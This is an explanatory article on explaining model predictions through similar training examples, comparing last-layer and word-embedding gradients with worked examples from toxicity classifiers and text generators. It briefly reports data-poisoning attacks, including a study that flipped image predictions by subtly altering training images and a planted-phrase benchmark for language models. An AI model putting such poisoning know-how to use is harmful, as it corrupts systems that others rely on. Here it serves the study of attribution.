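# Choosing layers and representation spaces for explaining predictions by similar training examples

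## What it means to explain a prediction by similar training examples

A similarity-based explanation accounts for a model's prediction by showing the training examples that the model treats as most similar to the input. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from a classifier that sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic. One toxic comment tells someone that they will get no answers because they are "too lazy to remember anything". A training comment labelled non-toxic mocks people too lazy to fix tags themselves, accuses them of supporting an AI takeover and ends with a call to "kill it now". The pair's score is −9.2. The negative score means that training on the second comment worked against classifying the first as toxic. The shared word "lazy" accounts for −7.6 of the score.

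The same training comment also influences the prediction for a second toxic comment, which mentions the lazy days of summer and then advises the reader to end their life. The score is −3.45, and nearly all of it comes from the word "end". So a moderator can learn which training comments matter to a prediction and, with this method, which words connect them to the new comment.

Which training examples count as similar depends on the layer used to measure similarity. Yeh and colleagues also ranked training comments for a mock-official notice that urges a Wikipedia administrator to kill himself, although the dataset labels it non-toxic. They did this once with the model's last layer and once with its first, the word-embedding layer. With the last layer, the two toxic comments that count most strongly against the non-toxic label are a complaint about an unhelpful administrator and a rant about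 warnings sent to a shared internet address. With the embedding layer, the top two both contain the word "kill". Yeh and colleagues argue that the first layer gives better explanations, but Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute this in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*.

### Scores and the vectors behind them

Every such list comes from a relevance score, a number that ranks the training examples for a given test input. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) define the explanation as the training example with the highest score, where an example is an input together with a label. Since the true label of a new input is unknown, they pair the test input with the label that the model predicted. They distinguish this kind of explanation from others that also use training data: examples that harm the model's performance, counter-examples that show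 how a prediction could have come out differently, and irregular examples. Part of the appeal is psychological. They cite a 2003 report in which users had more confidence in predictions when they saw similar cases than when they saw a list of contributing features, though confidence does not prove that the explanation is right.

Computing a score involves turning each example into a vector and comparing the vectors. The space containing these vectors is called the representation space, and there are two kinds to choose from.

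The first kind is the hidden state, the vector of activations that a layer produces for an input. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a vector and produces another. The hidden state depends on the input and the weights below it, but not on the label.

The second kind is the per-example gradient, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the model's weights. The loss measures how badly the model does on that example, and the gradient holds one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if one nudged that weight. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, starts from the loss and passes an error signal down through the layers. The error signal at a layer is the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output. If a classifier ends in a softmax, the function that turns raw outputs into probabilities, and trains on cross-entropy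 loss, the error signal at the top layer is the residual, which is the predicted class probabilities minus the one-hot label (a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere). For example, if the model gives a comment labelled toxic probabilities of 0.4 for non-toxic and 0.6 for toxic, the residual is (0.4, −0.4).

A gradient has one entry for each of the model's weights. BERT-base, a widely used text model, has 110 million weights, of which Yeh and colleagues count about 23 million in the word-embedding layer. Storing a full gradient for each of hundreds of thousands of training examples is often infeasible, which is why most people who compute such scores use one layer and why the choice of layer became an issue.

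Three ways of comparing two vectors are common. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. Euclidean distance measures how far apart the two points are, and it is negated so that higher still means more similar. These measures can rank the same training examples differently. Suppose the test vector is (1, 2) and two training vectors are (2, 1) and (4, 2), which point the same way but differ in length. The dot products are 4 and 8, so the longer vector ranks higher. The cosine is 0.8 for both, so they tie. The squared distances are 2 and 9, so the shorter vector ranks higher.

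Gradient length matters a great deal because examples that the model gets wrong have a high loss and tend to have long gradients. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, noticed that misclassified training examples score strongly for many different test inputs, and filtered these examples out before showing their lists. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) similarly warns that outliers with very large gradients get more credit than they deserve. The gradient cosine removes the effect of length by dividing by the lengths of both gradients. Only the division by the training gradient's length can change the ranking, because the test gradient's length is the same for every training example.

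### TracIn and influence functions

The dot product of two gradients has a meaning beyond geometry, and Pruthi and colleagues built their method on it. When stochastic gradient descent takes a step on a training example $z$, it moves the weights a short way against the gradient of that example's loss. To a first approximation, the loss on a test example $z'$ then falls by the learning rate (the size of the step) times the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the step that helps on $z$ also helps on $z'$; if they point in opposite directions, it hurts. TracIn adds up these effects over training:

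$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_i,z')$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at the time, and $\ell$ is the loss. The ideal version would follow every training step instead of a few checkpoints, and the scores of all the training examples would then add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. That version assumes that training uses one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic, because training that way would be far too slow. The first-order approximation seems sound enough. On a small network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximated and the actual change in loss at each step. Using only a few checkpoints loses some further accuracy, as *Understanding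 AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

Training examples with a positive score are proponents, because training on them lowered the loss on the test example. Those with a negative score are opponents. Pruthi and colleagues give a nice illustration from a classifier that assigns Wikipedia articles to categories. For the article on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, the category is office-holder, and the top proponents are other public officials. The top opponents are all in the category artist, and each has a foot in politics: a Renaissance poet who was also a politician, a boy-band singer who was one too, and a musician whose father was. These are the articles that taught the model to connect political vocabulary with artists. (Yeh and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the TracIn sum. The scores in their toxic-comment example fit the formula without it, so the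 sign used here is the original one.)

Influence functions, the older method, estimate how the test loss would change if we removed one training example and retrained the model. They avoid retraining by multiplying the gradient of the test loss, the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss), and the gradient of the training example's loss.

### The product identity

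The gradient of a whole layer looks like an unwieldy thing to compare, but for the layers that hold most of a network's weights it splits into two small pieces. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies the input entry $a_j$ and feeds the output entry $i$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore $d_i a_j$, where $d$ is the error signal at the layer's output. The full gradient is the table of all such products, which mathematicians call the outer product of $d$ and $a$. Now take a second example with input $a'$ and error signal $d'$, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up:

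$$\sum_{i,j} d_i a_j\, d'_i a'_j=\Big(\sum_i d_i d'_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j a_j a'_j\Big)=(d\cdot d')(a\cdot a')$$

The similarity of two gradients is the similarity of the error signals times the similarity of the inputs.

For example, suppose the layer is the last one of the toxicity classifier, with non-toxic as the first class and toxic as the second. The test comment is labelled toxic, and the model predicts toxic with probability 0.5. Its input is $a=(1,2)$ and its error signal, the residual, is $d=(0.5,-0.5)$. A training comment, also labelled toxic, has a predicted probability of 0.6, with $a'=(2,1)$ and $d'=(0.4,-0.4)$. The dot product of the error signals is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.4, and that of the inputs is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so their product is 1.6. Computing the dot product from the full gradients gives the same result. The gradient table has rows (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1)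 for the test comment and (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, −0.4) for the training comment, and the four entrywise products are 0.4 each, which sum to 1.6.

Suppose next that the training comment had the opposite label and everything else stayed the same. Its residual would be (−0.6, 0.6), the error signals would contribute a factor of −0.6, and the product would be −2.4. Changing the label alone would turn the comment from a proponent into an opponent.

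Pruthi and colleagues derived the identity to save time. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the direct dot product takes 589,824 multiplications, one per weight, while the two short dot products take 1,536. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) compute these products during training, from error signals and layer inputs that backpropagation already provides, and never write out a per-example gradient. In their test this was more than 30 times faster than the naive method. The identity also shows that a gradient score combines the similarity of the error signals with the similarity of the inputs. Likewise, a layer's gradient cosine is the cosine of the error signals times the cosine of the inputs, which is 1 × 0.8 in the example with matching labels. With two classes, residuals lie on a single line, so the last layer's gradient cosine is the cosine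 of its inputs multiplied by 1 if the labels agree and by −1 if they don't.

Text needs one more step. A language model applies the same weight matrix at every position of the text, and the gradient for that matrix is the sum of the outer products from all the positions. The dot product of two such sums, as Wang and colleagues write it out, runs over all pairs of positions:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{t}(d_s\cdot d'_t)(a_s\cdot a'_t)$$

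where $s$ runs over the positions of the first text and $t$ over those of the second. Give the test comment above a second position, with input (0, 1) and error signal (−0.2, 0.2), and leave the training comment with one. The new pair adds −0.16 × 1, and the total drops from 1.6 to 1.44. Two texts of a hundred positions each produce 10,000 such terms, some positive and some negative. Agreement between error signals counts only in so far as the inputs at the same two positions also agree, so one cannot work out the score from a summary of each text's errors and a separate summary of its inputs.

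The identity covers weight matrices. It also covers a bias, the constant that a layer adds to its output, if we treat the bias as a weight on an input that is always 1. The bias's contribution is then just $d\cdot d'$. Other kinds of layer need their own formulas, and Wang and colleagues point to similar decompositions for them.

### How the candidate spaces follow from it

Seen this way, the candidate spaces differ in which parts of the product they keep.

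| Representation space | What the inputs contribute | What the error signals contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | similarity of the activations | nothing |
| Last-layer gradients | similarity of the last hidden states | agreement of the residuals |
| Middle-layer gradients | similarity of the activations, over pairs of positions | agreement of the signals passed down from the layers above |
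| Word-embedding gradients | 1 for the same word, 0 for different words | agreement of the signals passed down through the whole network |
| All-layer gradients | one such product for each layer, added together | the same |

Comparing hidden states by their dot product keeps only $a\cdot a'$. Because one layer's hidden state is the next layer's input, this is the next layer's gradient score without the error factor, so it does not depend on the label. In the numerical example, the hidden-state score is 4 whether the training comment is labeled toxic or non-toxic, while the gradient score changes from 1.6 to −2.4. Whether leaving out the label is a drawback depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to see which texts the model represents as similar may prefer a measure that annotators' labels don't affect.

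Using last-layer gradients restores the residuals to the comparison. A classifier usually computes its prediction from a single vector for the whole text, so the simple form of the identity applies, with no sum over positions. The residual reflects both the training example's label and how well the model fits it. If the model already classifies a training comment correctly with a probability of 0.99, the residual is 0.01 in each entry. Under the dot product, that comment gets one-fortieth of the score of the comment in the example, assuming both have the same hidden state.

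The word-embedding layer is a table with one vector per word, and looking up a word amounts to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of that word. At this layer, the input half is the dot product of two one-hot vectors, which is 1 if the words are the same and 0 if they differ. Only pairs of positions that hold the same word therefore contribute to the score, and each contributes the dot product of the error signals there. That is how Yeh and colleagues could trace −7.6 of the score in the opening case to "lazy". Both the size and the sign of that contribution come from the error signals, which have passed down through every layer above. If the training comment had used "idle" instead, the pair would have contributed zero. Texts with no word in common can still get a nonzero score, because the model adds the same start and end markers to every text. In the opening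 case those markers account for −0.35.

In the middle layers, neither half is trivial, because the inputs are activations that already mix a word with its context and the error signals have passed through only some of the layers.

Using all layers means adding up the per-layer gradient products. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, write the full gradient product as exactly this sum, with one error term times one activation term for each layer. The sum doesn't equalize the layers' contributions, so a layer with large gradients can dominate the total. The cosine of the full gradients also generally differs from the average of the layers' cosines.

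### Likeness and causal effect

A person who asks for similar training examples may want an example that the model treats as similar to the input, as a precedent that makes sense of the prediction, or an example whose removal would change the prediction. The moderator at the beginning may be content with the first kind, but an engineer who has to fix a wrong prediction needs the second.

A training example's similarity and the effect of removing it differ most clearly when the training data contain copies. Pruthi and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-identical examples is likely to have no effect, even though together they matter a good deal. A similarity measure would put all the copies at the top of the list. Conversely, the non-toxic comment about lazy people and tags would make a poor precedent for a toxic verdict, but it may be the one to remove if the classifier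 fails to flag insults about laziness. An explanation that shows only the highest-scoring examples leaves out such opponents.

The two aims call for different evidence. Hanawa and colleagues wanted examples that resemble the test example, and they designed checks of whether a score depends on the trained model at all and whether it returns examples of the right class. Yeh and colleagues wanted examples that affect the prediction, so they used the deletion test: remove the top-ranked training examples, retrain, and measure how the prediction changes. Removing proponents should lower the probability of the test example's true class, and removing opponents should raise it. For the toxicity data, they removed between 10 and 100 examples at a time and retrained ten times for each setting. Repetition is necessary because retraining alone changes predictions. They showed this with 40 comments that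 the model had misclassified with low confidence. After retraining with nothing removed, the new model classified them correctly about 30% of the time.

TracIn's formula measures similarity, but its derivation is causal. It estimates how much the training steps taken on an example lowered the test loss in the training run that actually took place. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that the other methods define influence by a change to the training set, whereas TracIn holds the training set fixed and tracks how the weights change during training. TracIn therefore doesn't estimate the effect of deleting an example, which also depends on what the model would have learned from the other examples without it. Wang and colleagues show how one might begin to account for this. Extending the approximation by one order adds a term that depends on the other examples in the same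 training batch, and this term lowers the score of an example that has many near-copies there. Influence functions do aim to estimate the effect of deletion, but they assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and Pruthi and colleagues doubt that modern networks often do.

The causal reading also depends on the training procedure. TracIn's derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to past gradients. Pruthi and colleagues expected the formula to keep its form under other optimizers, and Wang and colleagues used it as a stand-in for Adam and were satisfied with the results. Ding and colleagues were much less satisfied. They measured how single Adam steps changed the loss and found that these changes had a correlation of 0.84 with the plain gradient product, against more than 0.99 with a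 score that accounts for Adam's rescaling. The choice of optimizer does not affect the reading of the score as likeness, because that reading only compares the directions of two gradients.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how easily the two readings are confused. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a large text collection and then had GPT-4 write new texts at growing distances from a training passage. For one passage, about a band's new line-up, the most distant text was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. For texts this distant, the original passages ranked on average around 20,900th out of some 320,000 by word overlap, but around 146th by the gradient product. Wang and colleagues conclude that training texts contribute to outputs that do not resemble them on the surface, and they draw implications for copyright. The ranks are good evidence that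 gradients detect similarities of topic that word overlap misses. They are weaker evidence that the passages affected the outputs, since the experiment did not involve removing the passages and retraining the model. The result may not be very stable either. When Ding and colleagues ran a smaller version on about 1,000 texts, the plain gradient product ranked the source 166th on average, even for queries that repeated part of it word for word. Wang and colleagues had found the source in first place for such queries.

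## The case for last-layer gradients

People who compute gradient scores for a large classifier usually use only its last layer. Yeh and colleagues, who argue against the practice in *First is Better Than Last*, remark that researchers often mention this choice only in their code. The obvious reason for it is to save computation and storage. A two-class classifier built on BERT-base has 110 million weights, of which only 768 × 2 = 1,536 are in the last layer. By the product identity, the 768 activations that enter the layer and the two residuals can replace those 1,536 derivatives. For 50,000 training comments, they take up about 150 megabytes at four bytes per number, whereas the full gradients would take 22 terabytes. Backpropagation is also unnecessary, because running the model forward gives the activations and the predicted probabilities, and the residuals can be computed from those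 probabilities and the label.

Last-layer scores take little compute, but that alone wouldn't justify using them. A stronger argument is that influence has a definite meaning at the last layer, which it often lacks in a deep network as a whole.

### Fixed features make the problem convex

If we hold all the lower layers fixed, each training example reaches the last layer as a fixed vector of features, and training that layer amounts to logistic regression. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Adding an L2 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, ensures that there is exactly one minimum. "The model without this training example" then refers to one set of weights, whatever the random seed or the order of the data, whereas retraining a whole network can produce many different sets of weights.

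Influence functions work well in this setting. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. For a misclassified test digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

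Influence is harder to estimate in deeper and wider networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on a small dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell considerably when they increased the depth to eight layers. For a small, shallow network, the correlation was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.51 without it.

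*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* lists five sources of error in influence functions for deep networks, and four of them disappear for a last layer with an L2 penalty. Influence functions resemble continued training from the final weights, which in a deep network may reach different weights than training from scratch. In a convex problem like this one, both reach the same weights. One can also train the layer to full convergence and invert its Hessian exactly, since the Hessian has only 1,536 rows in the example above. The penalty makes the Hessian invertible without the artificial damping term that people add for deep networks. The remaining error comes from treating the effect of removing an example as linear.

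Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that this error can be large. They fitted logistic regression to fixed features of images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal because they ignore how removing an example changes the Hessian. The problem grows as the number of weights approaches or exceeds the number of examples, as in a set of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each. Their correction divides each example's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the loss's curvature the example contributes. The estimate doubles for an example with h = 0.5 and grows by 1% for one with h = 0.01, so the correction can also change how examples rank. The corrected estimates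 closely matched the results of refitting.

Researchers still study influence at the last layer partly because convexity lets them find errors in their estimates, and in this case fix them, with little compute. Convexity doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate, however.

### Training only the head

In many applications, people freeze the lower layers of an existing network and train only a new last layer, the classification head, on their own data. Training examples can then affect only the head's weights, so the last-layer score omits none of their effects. In TracIn's formula, a frozen layer has a learning rate of zero, so its term is zero even if its gradient is large. Including the lower layers at the head's learning rate would credit examples with effects they did not have during training.

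Some of the early influence results on images come from this setting. Koh and Liang took Inception v3, an image classifier, froze all but its top layer, and trained that layer on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, which they note is equivalent to logistic regression on the network's features. For a test image of a clownfish, the two most helpful training images showed that the network had learned the distinctive markings of clownfish, but some of the most helpful images were of dogs.

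They then used influence to attack the model. For each of 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they looked for a change to one training image, too small for a person to notice, that would flip the prediction after retraining. They succeeded for 335 of the images, or 57%, and with ten altered training images they flipped all but one. This is strong causal evidence, because they retrained the layer each time. (Not all of their experiments used frozen features. They also trained a small convolutional network from end to end, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss.)

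This completeness covers only the data that trained the head. If the network confuses two kinds of fish because of a gap in the images that trained its features, no ranking of the 1,800 dog and fish images will reveal the cause.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, developed the purest form of last-layer explanation. They write the model's output itself as a sum with one term for each training example:

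$$s(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,(a_i\cdot a'),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{d_i}{2\lambda n}$$

Here $s(x')$ contains the test input's class scores before the softmax, $a'$ and $a_i$ are the last hidden states of the test input and of training example $i$, $d_i$ is that example's residual, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ has one entry per class. A training example therefore contributes a lot to a class score if its hidden state resembles the test input's and its coefficient for that class is large. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory.

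The formula holds for lower layers of any form, as long as the last layer has an L2 penalty and its weights $W$ are at a stationary point of the penalized loss. At such a point, the average gradient of the examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i a_i^\top$, and the gradient of the penalty, $2\lambda W$, add up to zero. Solving for $W$ expresses the weights as a sum over training examples, and multiplying by $a'$ gives the formula.

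For example, suppose there are two training comments, a toxic one with hidden state (1, 0) and a non-toxic one with hidden state (0, 1), and let λ be 0.072. At the minimum, the model gives each comment's own label a probability of 0.8. The coefficients for the toxic class are then 0.2 / (2 × 0.072 × 2) = 0.69 for the toxic comment and −0.69 for the non-toxic one. A test comment with hidden state (2, 1) gets a toxic score of 0.69 × 2 − 0.69 × 1 = 0.69 and a non-toxic score of −0.69, each made up entirely of contributions from the two training comments. The softmax of these scores gives a toxic probability of 0.8.

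Such a sum is exact, but its terms don't predict the effect of deleting an example. Refitting without one example generally changes the residuals of the others, and therefore their coefficients. Unlike last-layer TracIn, the formula omits the test input's residual, so one can use it to explain the score of any class without assuming a label for the test input. However, Pruthi and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to explain the test loss with it.

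Networks rarely finish training with the last layer at a stationary point, so the method requires refitting that layer. For an existing model, Yeh and colleagues (2018) refit the layer with a penalty to reproduce the model's own output probabilities. The residual is then the gap between the refitted and the original probabilities, so a training label matters only through what the original model learned from it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the decomposition reproduced the refitted model's outputs almost perfectly. Refitting took about 7 seconds. Scoring the whole training set for one test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

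In their best example, a model mistook 12 of 181 test photographs of antelopes for deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. These four show antelopes next to larger animals, such as zebras or elephants, and are labeled as the larger animal. This explains how the model learned to suppress the antelope class, and it suggests relabeling or removing the images.

But showing the same images for every mistake is also a weakness. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, representer points tend to rank nearly the same training examples highest for all test inputs of a class, because examples with a high loss have large coefficients. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports that a small penalty λ, which the 2018 paper recommends, tends to give the coefficients more weight than the similarity to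 the test input. With λ at 0.003, the method did well on handwritten characters, less well on ImageNet photographs, and failed on two versions of CIFAR-10.

### What last-layer scores miss

When training also changes the lower layers, two examples can look the same at the last layer but have had different effects. For example, a tiny toxicity classifier might take as input the numbers of insults and threats in a comment. Its lower layer multiplies each count by a weight, currently 1 for both, and adds the results to get a single hidden value. The last layer multiplies that value by −0.5 for the non-toxic score and by 0.5 for the toxic score.

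One toxic training comment contains a single insult, and another contains a single threat. Both have a hidden value of 1, so both get a toxic probability of 0.73 and a residual of (0.27, −0.27). A toxic test comment with two insults has a hidden value of 2, a toxic probability of 0.88 and a residual of (0.12, −0.12). The last-layer gradient score between the test comment and each training comment is 0.13.

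In the lower layer, both training comments have an error signal of −0.27, but it multiplies a different input for each comment. With a learning rate of 1, a step on the insult comment raises the insult weight from 1 to 1.27, which raises the test comment's hidden value from 2 to 2.54. A step on the threat comment raises only the threat weight, so the test comment's hidden value stays at 2. The lower-layer scores reflect this difference, with 0.06 for the insult comment and 0 for the threat comment. If the lower layer had been frozen, both weights would have stayed at 1, and the two comments really would have had the same effect.

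Adding earlier checkpoints helps only if the two comments still differed at the last layer at those checkpoints. The problem also occurs outside toy models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes attacks that plant harmful training examples. Some of these attacks show up clearly in the last layer, while others on the same architecture and dataset show up only in the first.

### Models that generate text

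In 2022, Yeh and colleagues found that deleting the examples ranked highest by last-layer scores changed predictions very little. They attributed this to gradients cancelling one another, which happens when different examples push the same weights in opposite directions, so that even large gradients barely move the weights. But they studied models trained as a whole to produce a single classification score, and they note in a footnote that the finding may not hold if only the last layer is fine-tuned or if the output is generated text. The first exception fits the argument about frozen features. The second is harder to assess because a text generator's last layer is very different from a classifier's.

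That layer, often called the language-model head, scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary at each position in the text. Even this one layer has about 130 million weights in a model with 7 billion, according to Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*. Their method, RISE, nevertheless uses only this layer, and they ran it on models of up to 32 billion weights. They argue that the earlier studies of layer choice dealt with classifiers and don't settle which layers to use for text generators.

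Part of the reason for using last-layer gradients is again that they take less time and storage. The hidden states and residuals come from the forward pass. The 128 most probable tokens plus the correct one make up about 0.24% of the vocabulary but hold 99.6% of the residual's squared length. RISE compresses the residuals and hidden states further by adding their entries into a small number of random buckets with random signs, which roughly preserves dot products. For 5,000 texts and a model with 1 billion weights, the vectors took 44 seconds to compute and 61 megabytes to store. RapidIn, which compresses full gradients, needed 27 minutes and 1.6 gigabytes, and it ran out of memory on the largest model.

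Ran and colleagues' other reason is that gradients are largest at the head. In the 32-billion-weight model, the head's squared gradient was up to 27.8 times that of the average layer. This argument is weaker, because large gradients may not distinguish one training example from another, and the criticism of late layers is that their large gradients cancel. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that size alone doesn't ensure useful rankings. They also measured how much the cosine similarities between hidden states vary, and found that the variation shrinks in the middle layers and rises again near the last.

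However, the residuals treat synonyms as unrelated tokens. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", the residual-based score ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" above "Feline dozing on coverlet". RISE therefore adds a second score, which first uses the head's weights to turn each residual into a direction in the space of token vectors. This score reversed the order of the two texts. The converted residual is the error signal that backpropagation would pass to the layer below, so RISE goes slightly beyond the last layer's gradient.

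Ran and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked texts belonged to the right category. The categories were texts with a planted phrase ("howdy!"), texts on finance or medicine, and well-formed text rather than junk. TrackStar is a gradient method that corrects for the optimizer. These results are for a model with 6.9 billion weights, and a score of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Method | Planted phrase | Finance or medicine | Well-formed text or junk | Average |
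|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 | 0.912 |
| TrackStar | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 | 0.732 |
| RapidIn | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 | 0.737 |

RISE has the best average, but it comes first only on the planted-phrase task, which accounts for almost all of its lead over RapidIn. A method that compares errors token by token probably has an advantage when the target is a fixed phrase. The methods also differ in how they normalize and compress gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice.

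For each method, Ran and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the 5,000 texts it ranked highest out of 50,000. RISE's selection contained 87.6% well-formed text, against 65.1% for TrackStar's, and the model trained on it predicted other well-formed text better. This supports using last-layer scores to choose training data, but it doesn't address the objection from the deletion tests, which concerns particular outputs.

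## The case for word-embedding gradients

In the toy classifier above, the insult comment and the threat comment were indistinguishable at the last layer because the layer below had already merged the two counts. One remedy is to compare examples at the bottom of the network, where each word still has its own weights. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues proposed TracIn-WE, which does this by restricting TracIn to the word-embedding layer. They reported that deleting its top-ranked examples changes predictions 4 to 10 times as much as deleting those ranked highest by last-layer scores. Later work has contested this finding. Using a different test, Vitel and Chhabra found that embeddings were the best layer for plain TracIn on RoBERTa-Large but not on larger models.

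### A sum over shared words

The embedding layer seems an odd choice for anyone who wants to save memory, because it is so large. But for any one text, the gradient is zero for every word that doesn't occur in it, so only the words that both texts contain add to the score:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(x,x')=\sum_{w\in x\cap x'} g_w(x)\cdot g_w(x')$$

Here $g_w(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on text $x$ with respect to the embedding of word $w$. It equals the error signal at the word's position, or the sum of the error signals if the word occurs more than once. Yeh and colleagues call each term of the formula's sum the word gradient similarity. The formula covers a single checkpoint, and the full score multiplies it by the learning rate and sums the results over three to five checkpoints from the part of training where the loss was still falling. A "word" is a token, so unusual names count as several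 words. For example, PeopleSoft, a software company, becomes "peoples" and "oft".

For example, suppose each embedding has two entries. A test comment contains "lazy", with error signal (2, 1), and "you", with error signal (1, 0). A training comment contains "lazy", with error signal (−1, −1); "tags", with (0.5, 0.5); and "you" twice, with (0.3, 0) and (−0.1, 0.2). "Lazy" contributes 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −3. The two training error signals for "you" add up to (0.2, 0.2), so "you" contributes 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.2. "Tags" contributes nothing because the test comment doesn't contain it, so the score is −3 + 0.2 = −2.8.

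Yeh and colleagues print this formula, like TracIn's, with a minus sign that doesn't match their numbers. In the opening case, a non-toxic training comment gets a score of −9.2 for a toxic test comment. If that score included the minus sign, the dot product would be +9.2, and training the model to label one remark about laziness non-toxic would have made it rate another as more toxic. Vitel and Chhabra leave the minus sign out when they restate TracIn-WE, so the sign is probably a mistake.

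For BERT-base, storing the gradients takes 768 numbers for each distinct word in a text, so long texts need a lot of storage. Yeh and colleagues therefore propose a top-k version, which keeps only the k positions with the largest error signals in each text. They set k to 10 and didn't tune it. This leaves at most 7,680 numbers per text, or about 1.5 gigabytes for 50,000 comments at one checkpoint. That is ten times what the last layer needs, but the full embedding gradients would take 4.6 terabytes. The top-k version also stops unimportant words from dominating a score by occurring many times, because their error signals are small and rarely among the top k.

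The computation is slower than at the last layer but still manageable, because two texts typically share fewer than five words, so each pair needs only a few short dot products. On a small convolutional network for text, Yeh and colleagues measured 0.0004 seconds per pair for TracIn-WE and 0.000008 for last-layer TracIn. Ranking 50,000 training examples for one test input would take 20 seconds instead of 0.4. Influence functions are impractical at the word-embedding layer because they would require inverting a matrix with millions of rows. Even on that network's second layer, with only 6,400 weights, influence functions took 0.1 seconds per pair, plus 3.5 seconds to prepare each training example.

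### What the error signal adds

TracIn-WE takes context into account, even though its formula looks like word matching. Comparing the embeddings themselves would only match words, because "lazy" has the same embedding in every text. TracIn-WE instead compares the gradients of those embeddings, which differ from text to text because the error signal passes back through layers that combine each word with its neighbours. The gradient for "lazy" therefore reflects how the model used the word in that particular text.

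The opening case illustrates this because the training comment and both test comments contain "lazy" and "end". For the test comment about someone "too lazy to remember anything", "lazy" contributes −7.6 and "end" −0.3. For the one about the lazy days of summer, "lazy" contributes −0.25 and "end" −3.12. The contribution of "lazy" is thirty times larger where the word is an insult, whereas a count of shared words would treat the two test comments much alike.

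The contributions that Yeh and colleagues list don't add up to their totals. For the first test comment they sum to −9.00 instead of −9.2, which rounding could explain, since four of the seven entries have only one decimal. For the second they sum to −2.98 instead of −3.45, a gap too large for rounding. The likely cause is that the list leaves out punctuation, which BERT treats as tokens. The second test comment and the training comment both contain commas and an apostrophe, while the first test comment has no punctuation. If this is right, punctuation contributed more to the second score than "lazy" did, so part of a score can come from tokens that are uninformative to the reader.

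Yeh and colleagues also examined the word "not" in sentence pairs that they wrote themselves. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their reference pair was "I think he is very annoying" and "I do not like him", which is an entailment. They compared the gradient for "not" in this pair with its gradient in three others:

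| Pair compared with the reference | Label | Word gradient similarity for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading is very boring; "I do not like to read" | entailment | 0.34 |
| Reading is very boring; "I do not hate burying myself in books" | contradiction | −0.12 |
| She "not only" started the piano before she could speak; she has made music for very long | entailment | −0.05 |

All three pairs contain "not" once, so word matching would score them equally. When "not" negates the sentence, the similarity is positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ. It is close to zero for "not only", which negates nothing.

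The signs are more informative than the sizes. The model gave the correct labels probabilities between 0.65 and 0.93, so the residual for the correct class could be up to five times as large in one pair as in another, and the dot product grows with the residual. Differences in confidence might explain much of the gap in size between 0.34 and −0.05. Yeh and colleagues checked that "not" matters about equally in all four pairs, but they measured the gradient of the prediction, whereas the similarity uses the gradient of the loss. Four invented sentence pairs can only illustrate the mechanism, and deletion tests are needed to show whether it finds influential examples in real data.

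### The deletion tests

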